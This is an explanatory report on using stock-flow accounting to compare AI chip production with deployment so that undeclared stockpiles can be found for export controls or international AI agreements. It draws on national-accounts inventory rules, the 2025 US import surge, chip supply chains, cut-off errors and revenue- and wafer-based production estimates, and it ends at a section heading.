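# Stock-flow accounting of AI chips: can production minus deployment reveal undeclared stockpiles?

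## How national accounts treat goods produced but not yet sold

Stock-flow accounting of AI chips compares the number of chips made with the number that can be found installed. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. If factories make more of these chips in a year than data centres appear to install, someone may be hiding the rest. That possibility matters to governments that restrict exports of AI chips, and it would matter more to any that agreed to limit how many they run. But a chip can also be missing from the installed count because it is on a ship, in a distributor's warehouse, or in a crate beside a data centre that has no power yet. The statisticians who compile national accounts, the records behind a country's gross domestic product (GDP), face a version of this problem for every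 kind of good and have detailed rules for it.

### Stocks, flows and the inventory identity

A stock is a quantity at a moment, such as the chips in a warehouse at midnight on 31 December. A flow is a quantity over a period, such as the chips that arrived there during the year. Flows change stocks:

closing stock = opening stock + what came in − what went out

GDP is a flow. It measures what an economy produces in a period, whether or not anybody buys it in that period. To make spending add up to production, the accounts treat a producer with unsold goods as having acquired them from itself. Economists call this entry inventory investment, or the change in inventories:

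output = sales + change in inventories

A firm that makes 100 chips in a quarter and sells 80 has inventory investment of 20. If it makes 100 again in the next quarter and sells 115, its output is still 100 and its inventory investment is −15. Over the two quarters, its stock grows by 5.

The identity gives only the change in a stock. If inventory investment is 20 chips, the warehouse could now hold 20 chips or 20,000. Finding the size of the stock requires an opening figure or a starting date early enough for the stock to have been close to zero. The result also depends on whose sales are counted. When a chipmaker sells to a distributor, the chipmaker's inventories fall and the distributor's rise, but the total number of unsold chips in the economy stays the same.

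### What the standard counts as inventory

The System of National Accounts (SNA) is the international standard for compiling these statistics. The UN Economic and Social Council adopted the current edition in June 2025 through a resolution, *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), which passed without a vote. The final edited text is not yet out, but the United Nations says the new edition keeps the basic theoretical framework of the 2008 edition. The inventory rules are in the chapter on the capital account, and the UK Statistics Authority's *SNA Chapters* (2024) reproduces a late draft of that chapter with the changes from 2008 marked.

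Under that draft, inventories are existing products that their owner holds to sell, use up in production or use in some other way later. Materials and supplies are inputs not yet used in production. Work in progress is output that its producer has not yet finished. Complete products count as finished goods only while the firm that produced them holds them. Goods for resale are those that wholesalers and retailers hold. Military items such as ammunition have a separate category.

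A good's inventory category depends on who holds it as well as what it is. In the draft's example, a battery is a finished good at the battery manufacturer and part of materials and supplies once a carmaker has it. An AI chip would likewise change category when it passes from the company that designed it to the company that builds it into a server. Work in progress matters more in short accounting periods than in long ones. AI chips spend months in fabrication and packaging, so a quarterly balance would include many unfinished chips.

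The change in inventories over a period is the value of entries minus withdrawals and recurrent losses. Recurrent losses are the wastage, accidental damage and pilfering that any business expects. Regular theft therefore lowers the recorded stock just as sales do, and the accounts don't track where the stolen goods go. This is harmless when measuring GDP, but it can be a problem when looking for hidden chips, because their owner could record them as lost.

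### Taking out price changes

The SNA does not count a rise in the price of stored goods as a change in inventories. Suppose a distributor holds the same 1,000 AI chips throughout a year in which their price rises from $30,000 to $33,000 each. The stock's value rises from $30 million to $33 million, but the recorded change in inventories is zero. The extra $3 million is a holding gain, which goes into a separate revaluation account because it did not come from production.

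Real firms sell and replace their stock, which makes the gain harder to see. Suppose the distributor sells all 1,000 chips in December and replaces them at the new price. Under first-in-first-out accounting, its books record the outgoing chips at their old cost of $30 million and the incoming chips at $33 million, so inventories appear to grow by $3 million. A national accountant values the outgoing chips at their replacement cost on the day they leave, so withdrawals and entries are both $33 million and the recorded change in inventories is zero.

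The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, calls this correction the inventory valuation adjustment and publishes it separately. *Change in private inventories*, a data series on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database, gives the adjustment back to 1929. It was +$4.0 billion in 1930, when prices were falling and company books understated the change in physical stocks, and −$2.7 billion in 1933, when prices had begun to rise. The aim is to value the change in the physical volume of inventories, according to *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (Fox and McCulla, 2021).

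The SNA makes an exception for goods that improve in storage. Wine becomes a different product as it ages, so the expected rise in its value counts as production. AI chips do not improve in storage, and they tend to lose value as faster chips arrive. The dollar value of a chip inventory can therefore fall while the number of chips in it rises. Counting physical units avoids this problem, but most published inventory figures are in monetary terms.

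### Surveys and residuals

One of the two broad ways to measure the change in inventories is to ask the firms that hold them. The *Eurostat-OECD compilation guide on inventories* (2017) lists enterprise surveys, company financial reports and administrative records among the possible sources, and explains how to convert the data for use in national accounts. Statisticians first sort firms by accounting method. For firms that use first-in-first-out, they build a price index suited to the goods on the books and use it to convert opening and closing book values into constant prices. The difference is the change in volume, which they then express in the prices of the current period. For the distributor above, $30 million at $30,000 a chip and $33 million at $33,000 a chip both equal 1,000 chips, so the change is zero.

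This approach depends on firms answering, on their answers covering the right dates, and on the price index matching the goods they hold. It also tends to measure changes in inventories better than totals. According to the guide's foreword, balance-sheet data for inventories, which measure the stock itself, are often unavailable.

The other way is to work the figure out from everything else. All goods that enter an economy, from domestic production or from abroad, have to go somewhere: to exports, to consumption or to capital formation, which includes inventories. Setting aside sales of existing assets and goods held as stores of value, the change in inventories must be whatever remains:

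change in inventories = output + imports − exports − consumption − fixed investment

Consumption here includes goods that other producers use up as inputs. The formula is logically exact, but its result is very sensitive to measurement errors. Suppose the figures for a product show a supply of 1,000 units and uses of 950, which implies an inventory build-up of 50. If the true supply was 980, the true build-up was 30, so an error of about 2 per cent in supply made the published build-up two-thirds too high. Omitting a use also inflates the result. If 20 units left the country without passing through customs, the formula counts them as domestic inventory.

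The SNA draft in the UK Statistics Authority papers warns of this problem with goodwill, which accountants value as the purchase price of a company minus the net value of its identifiable assets and liabilities. The draft notes that this figure will also reflect "errors and omissions in the valuation of other assets and liabilities". Any residual likewise includes the errors made in measuring the other items.

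Publishing a statistical discrepancy is a more candid way to handle such mistakes. The value of what a country produces should equal the income that people and firms earn by producing it, but BEA estimates the two totals from largely separate data, and they never quite agree. BEA publishes the difference on its own line instead of absorbing it into inventories or profits, so readers can see roughly how far apart the two estimates are. Some economists average the two totals, and Econbrowser's *Alternative Estimates of Output* uses that average alongside GDP.

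A discrepancy shows only the net effect of errors, so two large mistakes in opposite directions can produce a reassuringly small one. A large discrepancy does not show which side is wrong. Concealed income would widen it, but so would a late survey return or a poor price index.

### The United States in early 2025

In the first months of 2025, American importers rushed goods into the country before new tariffs. A Federal Reserve (2025) note on the exporters' side of the surge found that it was concentrated in March, just before an announcement due on 2 April, and was especially large for the euro area and Taiwan. The surge was an unusually public test of whether statisticians can track imported goods into inventories.

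GDP should count only domestic production, so the accounts subtract imports because consumption, investment and inventories already include them. Imports therefore do not lower GDP in themselves. If a firm imports $10 billion of goods and stores them, the accounts subtract $10 billion as imports and add $10 billion to inventories, leaving GDP unchanged. If the import figures include the goods but the inventory figures omit them, measured GDP is $10 billion too low.

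Patrick Higgins, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, reports in *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter* (2025) that goods imports grew at an annual rate of 50.9 per cent and took 4.79 percentage points off GDP growth, while inventories added back 2.25 points. His model, which relies on the published monthly data, had forecast that inventories would add only 0.30 points. Part of the difference came from BEA manually raising its March inventory estimate to allow for the imports, because the usual Census Bureau data apparently did not show enough of them.

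BEA's announcement did not make the size of the correction clear, so outsiders tried to infer it. Higgins estimated it at between 0.84 and 1.02 percentage points of growth, and cited a *Wall Street Journal* estimate of 1.2. Goldman Sachs, quoted by Econbrowser, thought that inventory investment was still "significantly understated" even after the correction.

Two weeks after the first GDP release, Higgins's model estimated inventory investment at $94 billion and BEA estimated it at $140 billion, both at annual rates and in 2017 prices. The gap of $46 billion a year equals about $11.5 billion of goods in the quarter itself, enough to buy some 380,000 AI chips at $30,000 each. The goods were mostly not chips, but two competent estimates that drew on many of the same official data still differed by this much about goods nobody was trying to hide.

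In its second estimate, BEA updated the correction and moved much of it from drug wholesalers to chemical manufacturers, so the first estimate seems to have attributed the stock to the wrong holders. Haver Analytics gives the revised contribution of inventories as 2.64 points, up from 2.25. By the third estimate, BEA (2025) had also lowered its figure for imports, including imports of capital goods. A residual computed in April would therefore have changed by June even if actual stocks had not.

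Gold imports caused a different kind of error. Investors were shipping gold into the United States, but the American accounts do not count gold bought as a store of wealth as investment, so it must also be removed from imports. Forecasters who left it in greatly overestimated the fall in GDP. The standard version of Higgins's model predicted that GDP would shrink at a rate of 2.7 per cent, while the version that excluded gold predicted 1.5 per cent. Counting gold in imports but not in investment therefore added 1.2 points to the predicted contraction. BEA's first estimate was a contraction of 0.3 per cent.

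Much of the distortion reversed in the second quarter. Richter's *Whacked Down by Plunging Inventories and Whacked Up by Plunging Imports* describes how imports and inventories both fell, while GDP grew at 3.0 per cent after a first-quarter decline that BEA had by then put at 0.5 per cent. One would expect this pattern when firms bring goods in early and run them down later. A stockpile that someone meant to keep would not show the same reversal, but nobody could have distinguished the two from a balance drawn up in March.

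### Chips in the buyer's warehouse

Some of the imports that analysts looked for in the inventory figures belonged under fixed investment. BEA (2025) highlighted computers, peripherals and parts among the capital goods imported during the quarter. Much of this equipment goes straight to the firm that will use it, and then it counts as fixed investment. Apricitas' *Tariffs are Already Stalling the Economy* notes that investment in foreign equipment offset a significant part of the import jump. Axios' *First Trump-era GDP report signals mass tariff preparation* (2025) likewise reported that business spending grew at nearly 10 per cent, with a surge in equipment that firms might have bought early to avoid tariffs. Investment continued to draw in imports beyond that quarter. In *Tariffs, Investment, and the Missing Trade Collapse*, Ferrante, Prestipino and colleagues (2026) included the AI-driven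 investment boom in a model built to explain why American imports rose in 2025 despite the highest tariffs since the Great Depression.

For AI chips, the most important rule is the one that separates inventories from fixed investment. Fixed assets are produced assets that a producer uses repeatedly for more than a year, and a chip in a data centre fits that definition well enough. Under paragraph 11.61 of the SNA draft, the accounts record a fixed asset when ownership passes to the unit that intends to use it in production, which is not necessarily when the asset is "put to use". Under another paragraph, a capital good that its owner sells before ever using it still counts as an existing fixed asset.

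A cloud company therefore makes a fixed investment when it takes ownership of 10,000 AI chips, even if it leaves them in their crates. The chips do not count as inventories, so no statistic on inventory investment will include them, however long they stay there. The table follows a single chip through the accounts.

| Where the chip is | Who owns it | How the accounts treat it |
|---|---|---|
| In packaging, unfinished | The chip's producer | Work in progress |
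| Complete and unsold | The chip's producer | Finished goods |
| At a server factory, awaiting assembly | The server maker | Materials and supplies |
| At a distributor | The distributor | Goods for resale |
| In a crate at a data centre | The operator | Fixed investment, on change of ownership |
| Running | The operator | Fixed asset, with no new entry |

The accounts do not separate the last two rows, although that is the distinction someone looking for hidden chips most wants. Chips that a firm or state bought to hoard for its own later use would appear, if at all, as heavy investment.

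Ownership here means economic ownership, which lies with whoever bears the risks and takes the benefits of using the asset. An operator that takes on those risks and benefits by leasing chips has them on its own balance sheet, even if a finance company holds the legal title. If the buyer of a large system built to order effectively takes ownership while it is half-built, the draft treats the system as the buyer's work in progress until it is complete. That might apply to a supercomputer that a contractor is assembling on site, but it does not seem to apply to finished servers waiting for a building.

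The classification also depends on what the owner intends to do with the goods. The SNA counts government stocks of strategic materials as inventories. A state that bought chips to release to domestic companies in an emergency would presumably record an inventory, while one that meant to run the chips itself would record fixed investment, even though the crates could look identical.

### Firms without factories

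National accounts generally count unsold goods as inventories of the country where their owner is resident, wherever the goods are stored. Nvidia, for example, designs its AI chips in the United States and relies on other companies, chiefly in Taiwan, to manufacture them. Chips sitting in an Asian warehouse are American inventories if a company resident in the United States owns them, but if a foreign subsidiary owns them, they belong to the accounts of the country where that subsidiary is resident.

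The other entries depend on how the owner acquired the chips. A draft chapter of the 2025 SNA, the UN Statistics Division's *Globalization*, defines a factoryless goods producer as a firm that controls production and supplies the design but leaves the materials and manufacturing to a contractor. The contractor owns the goods until they are finished, then sells them to the firm. If the firm itself owns most or all of the materials and keeps ownership throughout, the draft calls the arrangement processing, and the contractor sells only a service. Nvidia's supply chain may well contain both arrangements, depending on who owns the wafers and memory at each stage. A half-made chip in Taiwan is Taiwanese work in progress if the contractor owns it and American work in progress if Nvidia does.

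The factoryless case is simpler. Suppose an American firm buys a finished chip from its Taiwanese contractor for $5,000 and sells it to a data centre in Malaysia for $20,000. The American accounts record an import of $5,000 and an export of $20,000, although the chip flew directly from Taiwan to Malaysia. If the firm has not sold the chip by the end of the quarter, the accounts record no export and add the chip to American inventories.

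The SNA values finished goods entering inventories as if their producer had sold them at that moment, which in this case means about $20,000 per chip. Company accounts normally carry unsold goods at cost, which is nearer $5,000 per chip. An inventory of $1 billion would then represent 50,000 chips on the first basis and 200,000 on the second, so anyone converting a dollar figure into a number of chips has to know which basis it uses.

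Location causes a similar difficulty, because customs records track goods crossing borders while national accounts track changes of ownership. The UN draft acknowledges that the two can differ in these arrangements. If an analyst takes Taiwan's exports from its national accounts and America's imports from customs data, a chip that Nvidia has bought but left in a Taiwanese warehouse will appear as an export but not as an import, just as a chip that disappeared in transit would.

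## Setting up the balance for AI chips

A search for hidden chips has to count physical chips by location, because a chip's owner and value can change while it sits in storage. It also requires rules for when a piece of silicon counts as a chip and when a chip counts as installed.

### From wafer to running data centre

An AI chip begins on a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory prints many copies of one circuit. Nvidia uses factories owned by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). The wafer is then cut into dies, each with one copy of the circuit, and some dies do not work. In packaging, a contractor mounts the good dies beside stacks of fast memory, which Nvidia buys from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. The packaged part is the finished accelerator. It makes sense to start counting at this stage because an unpackaged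 die may still fail or wait months for memory.

The factory presumably owns a wafer while working on it, since Nvidia's suppliers buy most of the raw materials. Nvidia may buy memory and some other components itself. It takes ownership of the chips at some point before final assembly. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron then assemble and test the final product, usually without owning the chips inside.

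Nvidia delivers some chips as single modules and others inside whole racks. Its direct customers include server makers, system integrators and distributors, so a chip may have two or three more owners before it reaches a data centre. In its *Methodology* for estimating chip sales, the research group Epoch AI cites a 2023 article that put servers packaged by Nvidia at about 20 per cent of the company's data-centre revenue. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembled or sold the rest. Nvidia's share may well have changed, because most of its later Blackwell chips go into racks of 72.

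Google's chips have a shorter supply chain. Google designs the overall architecture of its TPU, while Broadcom, another chip designer, handles the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. A finished TPU awaiting delivery to Google therefore probably belongs to Broadcom, even if Google is the only possible buyer.

The final stage takes outsiders the longest to observe. The operator, who may own or lease the chips, installs the servers in racks inside a building and connects power, cooling and networking before switching them on. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, is meant to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, whether or not they are online. Its totals therefore measure supply, including chips still in crates.

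### The boundary

To keep track of uranium and plutonium, nuclear accountants first define a space and a period. Avenhaus and Jaech, in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space*, call these the material balance area and the material balance period. For AI chips, the area could be the world, a country or a company.

A world balance has no imports or exports, so smuggling cannot distort it, but it needs figures for every maker and every large owner. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, made a rough attempt using Epoch AI's data, in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips had a known corporate owner. They judged that much of the remaining 4.5 million could also be traced, leaving about a million unaccounted for, and they treat that as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit depends on their guess about how many more chips could be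 traced, and it assumes that known owners have no secret sites. A world balance also does not show where the missing chips are.

A country is the natural boundary for a government's balance, because export licences and treaties apply to countries. The balance should then count every chip in the country, including those that foreign companies own, and exclude chips that the country's own companies run abroad. This boundary adds two terms, imports and exports, each with its own errors.

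Companies have the best records, since they keep invoices and asset registers that an auditor can inspect. But a chip's owner and its user are often different companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes the computing capacity that AI developers use from the capacity they own, and Nvidia's own cloud division mostly rents back chips that Nvidia has sold. If an owner and its tenant both declare the same 10,000 chips, the double count can hide the disappearance of 10,000 others. A company-level balance therefore needs a rule that only one of them reports the chips.

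### The unit

It is safest to count each chip model separately, because a surplus of one model then cannot hide a shortage of another. Even for a single model, people differ on what counts as one chip. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of 6 million Blackwell GPUs shipped outside China. Epoch AI points out that he was counting dies, and each Blackwell package holds two, so the number of accelerators was 3 million. Anyone who subtracted a count of installed packages from Huang's figure would have concluded that 3 million chips were missing, even if every package had been installed.

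The alternative is to add up computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak number of 8-bit operations per second that one Nvidia H100 can perform. To convert a quantity of another chip, Epoch AI divides that chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 on this measure, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100e.

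This lets an analyst combine chips from different makers, and it suits an agreement that limits total capacity. But the conversion relies on a specification sheet and leaves out memory, which can matter a great deal in practice. The H200, for example, has 141 gigabytes of memory, while the H100 has 80. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips when comparing hardware for running AI models.

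The bigger problem for a search is that converting chips to H100e can hide a shortage of one model behind a surplus of another. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) describes the B30A, a chip that Nvidia proposed to sell to China, as having half the reported performance of the flagship B300. Two B30As therefore count as much as one B300. Suppose that a company should hold 10,000 of each according to its purchase records, but it declares 9,000 B300s and 12,000 B30As. In H100e, the missing 1,000 B300s and the extra 2,000 B30As cancel out. Counting all chips together would show only a surplus of 1,000. Only a separate balance for each model would reveal that the company has lost track of some B300s and acquired B30As from a source outside the records.

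It is therefore better to balance each chip model separately before converting to H100e. Public data often don't allow this, because chipmakers seldom publish sales by model.

### The dates

A short accounting period gives earlier warning, but chips in transit will make up much of the gap between production and deployment. A longer period reduces their share, though any missing chips may have disappeared long before the balance is ready. The opening date matters more than the length of the period, because the method can reveal only chips that disappear after that date.

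One way to set the opening balance is to take a census of existing chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest building one from chipmakers' records and any government registries. They think it could reach very high coverage fairly easily, since a small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect more difficulty because millions of relevant chips already exist and they know of no central system that has tracked them.

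A census also can't detect chips that were hidden before it began. If a country hides 20,000 chips before the count and keeps them hidden, they are missing from both the opening and closing stock, so the gap is zero every year. The remedy is to start the accounts from an earlier date. They need not go back far to cover most chips, because shipments have grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the last two years' chips would make up a large majority of the stock even if no chip ever wore out.

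### The balance for an invented country

With those choices made, the balance is:

unexplained gap = opening declared stock + production + imports − exports − retirements − closing declared stock

Declared stock is the sum of installed, stored and in-transit chips. For a country, in-transit chips are those already inside the border and on their way to a warehouse or data centre. The formula rearranges the inventory identity from national accounts, using a declared closing stock instead of an unknown one. It also matches the equation in *Material Unaccounted for*, a U.S. Department of Energy glossary entry on nuclear accounting. That equation adds increases to the opening inventory, then subtracts decreases and the inventory physically present at the end.

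Consider a country that makes no AI chips and uses a single model. Its balance runs from 31 December 2025 to 31 December 2026.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---:|
| Opening declared stock (90,000 installed, 10,000 not) | 100,000 |
| Plus production | 0 |
| Plus imports | 60,000 |
| Minus exports, all of them re-exports | 15,000 |
| Minus retirements of installed chips | 5,000 |
| **Stock that should remain** | **140,000** |
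| Minus declared as installed | 112,000 |
| Minus declared as stored | 14,000 |
| Minus declared as in transit | 6,000 |
| **Unexplained gap** | **8,000** |

A cruder method would subtract new installations from supply. Operators installed 27,000 chips, of which 22,000 raised the installed stock from 90,000 to 112,000 and 5,000 replaced retired chips. With 60,000 chips imported, 33,000 would appear to be missing, about four times the real gap.

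Most of the 33,000-chip difference has an innocent explanation. Re-exports took 15,000 chips out of the country, and the declared uninstalled stock grew by 10,000, from 10,000 to 20,000. Subtracting both leaves the 8,000 in the table. Someone who ignored both and also forgot about retirements would count only 22,000 new installations and report 38,000 missing chips.

In principle even 8,000 is too many. The U.S. Department of Energy entry distinguishes countable items, for which the difference should be zero, from bulk material such as powder, for which measurement errors always leave some difference. Chips are countable, but an analyst who estimates imports from revenue and installations from satellite images will also make errors, and needs to know their likely size before drawing any conclusion.

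### A cut-off error

Part of the 8,000 could also come from mismatched reporting dates. Nvidia's financial year ends on the last Sunday in January, and its fiscal 2027 runs for 53 weeks, from 26 January 2026 to 31 January 2027. An analyst might take the invented country's imports from a seller that uses those dates, while the country declares its stocks on 31 December.

The seller's figure leaves out chips that arrived between 1 and 25 January 2026, say 3,000, and includes chips that arrived in January 2027, say 7,000, which came too late for the closing declaration. Imports for the calendar year were therefore 56,000 instead of 60,000. This cut-off error accounts for 4,000 of the 8,000 missing chips, so the true gap is 4,000.

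The two Januaries would nearly have cancelled if deliveries had been steady. In a growing market they don't, and the error has the same sign every year while growth continues, so adding more years will not average it away. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026 was $96.2 billion, 106 per cent higher than a year earlier. Epoch AI converts such figures to calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate of sales within each reporting period. This removes much of the error, though Epoch AI says the method is slightly imperfect when sales are growing. Monthly delivery records would be better, as would a declaration date that matches the seller's accounts.

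A cut-off error can also arise when all the dates agree. If one source counts chips as they leave the packaging plant and another counts them once they are running, every chip between those two points appears to be missing.

### Uninstalled, undeclared and diverted chips

A chip is uninstalled if a buyer has received it but is not yet running it. It is undeclared if its holder conceals it from an authority entitled to know about it. It is diverted if it has gone to someone other than its declared buyer, or somewhere other than its declared destination. A smuggled chip in a secret warehouse is all three, but most other combinations are also possible.

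The invented country's 20,000 stored and in-transit chips are uninstalled but all declared, so they add nothing to the gap, whereas undeclared chips running in a secret data centre do add to it. The effect of diversion depends on where the chips go and whether they are declared. If a company sells 2,000 chips to an unauthorised buyer in the same country who declares them, the national balance closes, and only the seller's balance would show the loss. If the buyer takes them abroad without an export record, the gap appears in the country they left, and the country that receives them may show a surplus.

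Chips that disappear on the way to a country may not show up in its balance. If the exporter records 60,000 chips shipped and the destination's customs agency records 58,000 received, using the customs figure leaves the missing 2,000 out of the calculation. The IAEA, which inspects civil nuclear sites, calls this gap the shipper/receiver difference in its safeguards glossary, and its inspectors test it separately.

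A dishonest government could also hide the gap with false figures. In the invented country, it could report 13,000 retirements instead of 5,000. The IAEA glossary calls such entries "MUF tuners", after "material unaccounted for". They are discards, losses and corrections that a holder can adjust to get the desired result if nobody verifies them. The government could instead declare 120,000 installed chips when only 112,000 are there. The accounts would then balance, so someone would have to visit the data centres and count the chips to detect the false declaration.

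### Who would want the balance

Officials who enforce export controls would use the balance to check whether chips stay where their licences require. In October 2025, IFP described the aim of American policy as denying powerful AI computing to strategic rivals. For that purpose, the most useful balance is probably one for a third country that can buy chips lawfully and might pass them on. It should cover each chip model separately, since the rules treat models differently. Officials would most want to get the re-exports term right.

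The other users would be parties to an agreement limiting AI, if one ever exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most detailed proposal. It envisages a coalition led by the United States and China, whose members would locate existing chips, track new ones and ban clusters of more than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities. This standard is very demanding. If the invented country's 8,000 missing chips were H100s, they would be enough for 500 clusters at that limit.

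The first balance would be the most important for these parties. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if an agreement tracks every new chip from the factory, hidden capacity can consist only of chips that existed when the agreement began. Inspectors could then use the opening gap to estimate how much they had to look for. Scher and Thiergart also prefer following chips to hunting for secret data centres. There are tens of thousands of data centres worldwide, most of which probably hold no AI chips, while fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones.

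All this relies on governments declaring their own stocks, and they may lie. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that self-reports helped nuclear inspectors even when they were false, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. A national total of 112,000 installed chips is hard to refute without finding nearly all of them. If the country has to list the number at each site, a visit to one site could expose a false declaration. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would add inspections of suspected undeclared sites, and cameras at declared data centres to help show that chips stay there between visits.

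## Counting chips made and chips still held by their makers

Outsiders have to estimate the production term in the balance. A few companies design nearly all AI chips, and each knows how many its factories have delivered, but most don't publish the number. Outsiders can divide a company's sales revenue by the price of a chip to get the number sold, or they can calculate how many chips could be made from the supply of wafers, packaging and memory. The two estimates should differ by the number of chips that makers have finished but not sold, though in practice errors in both estimates also affect the difference.

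### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter, with separate figures for computing and networking. Epoch AI takes the computing figure, assumes that 95 to 99 per cent of it comes from hardware, and splits it among chip models using Nvidia executives' remarks to investors. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price.

The number of chips inferred from revenue depends heavily on the assumed price. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's computing revenue was $102.3 billion. Epoch AI estimates that H100s and H200s sold for between $25,000 and $32,000 on average in 2024. If every dollar had come from those chips, Nvidia would have sold 4.1 million of them at the lower price and 3.2 million at the higher one, a difference of about 900,000 chips. The price range is wide partly because large customers negotiate discounts, and partly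 because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, whose price also covers other components.

Outsiders have had one good chance to check the method against Nvidia's own figures. Besides the 3 million Blackwells, Jensen Huang disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, outside China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The combined total was only about 2 per cent too low, but the model had 300,000 too many Hoppers and 460,000 too few Blackwells. Anyone using it to compare production with deployment for each generation would have found several hundred thousand more Blackwells in data centres than the model's production estimate. Huang's figures are also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. He put revenue from the 4 million Hoppers at $100 billion, while Epoch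 AI estimates about $126 billion from the accounts.

Counting Google's chips takes an extra step because Google buys them from Broadcom. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $12.2 billion in its 2024 financial year, with roughly 65 to 70 per cent from custom accelerators. Subtracting the about $1 billion that Meta spent leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. To estimate the price per chip, Epoch AI divides the cost of making one by one minus Broadcom's profit margin. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,500 at a 60 per cent margin and $2,000 at 50 per cent, so the lower margin implies 25 per cent more chips from the same revenue. Epoch AI's median estimate of the TPUv7's price is $12,000, but one research firm put it at $8,000, which would imply 50 per cent more chips.

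AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, does not regularly report sales of its Instinct AI chips separately from those of its server processors. Epoch AI could only narrow Instinct revenue for the second quarter of 2025 to between $0.8 billion and $1.3 billion, and dividing that by a price to estimate the number of chips adds further uncertainty.

Estimates made without a revenue figure can have large errors, as happened with Amazon's chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI used evidence about data centres to estimate that Amazon had about 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips. A month later, Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed". If an analyst had used the first number for production and the second for deployment, 1.1 million chips would have appeared to be missing.

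The database also leaves out some makers, such as Meta, Microsoft and Intel. Epoch AI thinks they account for less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but 10 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100e it has counted would be 2 million H100e.

### From wafers, packaging and memory to chips

The inputs to count are advanced wafers, packaging capacity and the stacks of fast memory, known as high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Most leading chips use a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates how much of each input Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in 2024 and 2025, with these formulas:

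logic wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

memory cost = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Die yield is the share of dies that work, and packaging yield is the share of packages that do. Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package wastes the die and memory inside it as well as the packaging. If a chip contains two dies, each wafer makes half as many chips.

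Epoch AI starts with its own estimates of chip sales, adjusts them for inventories, and calculates how many wafers and how much memory the chips must have used. To estimate production, an analyst has to reverse the calculation and work from these inputs to chips. Suppose that a wafer holds 60 dies, 70 per cent of them work (the die yield), and 95 per cent of those survive packaging. Each wafer then makes about 40 single-die chips, and 100,000 wafers make about 4 million. If the die yield is 80 per cent instead, the same wafers make about 4.6 million.

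Die yields on advanced processes typically range from 50 to 85 per cent, and outsiders have to estimate them from analysts' reports, which makes hidden chips harder to detect. A factory could also divert chips by reporting a lower yield than it achieved and keeping the extra dies, and its wafer purchases would still look normal.

The total supply of wafers is easier to estimate. TSMC reports its revenue from each manufacturing process, and Epoch AI divides that by an assumed price per wafer. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from wafers made with its 3-nanometre process. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated 385,000. Epoch AI's figures for the four quarters of 2025 were 13, 6, 11 and 4 per cent higher than SemiAnalysis's, and its annual total was about 8 per cent higher. Epoch AI suggests that the real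 average price may have been higher than the fixed one it used.

An 8 per cent error in the supply of all advanced wafers would be nearly as large as all the wafers used for AI chips, because the four chip designers used only about 10 per cent of TSMC's advanced wafers in 2025. Most of the rest presumably went into phones and other devices.

Packaging and memory are much better guides, since the same four companies used about 87 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and 90 per cent of the world's HBM. But the supply figures for both are rougher. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates of 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, and assumes steady growth in between. For memory, it divides a supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's estimated market share.

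Outside estimates mostly agree with the results. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia used 187,000 packaging wafers in 2024, while JP Morgan estimated 192,000. The figures for Google in 2025 are further apart, at 81,000 and 96,000, perhaps because JP Morgan included chips that Broadcom made for other customers. The agreement is also evidence for the sales estimates, because Epoch AI calculated its packaging figures from them. For the same reason, *AI Chip Components* is a check on the revenue method and not an independent count.

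Inputs can reveal production before any sales appear. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) reports that Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000 packaging wafers for 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 377,000 in 2025. Bookings can change, and some of that capacity may have gone unused.

### The weeks between input and sale

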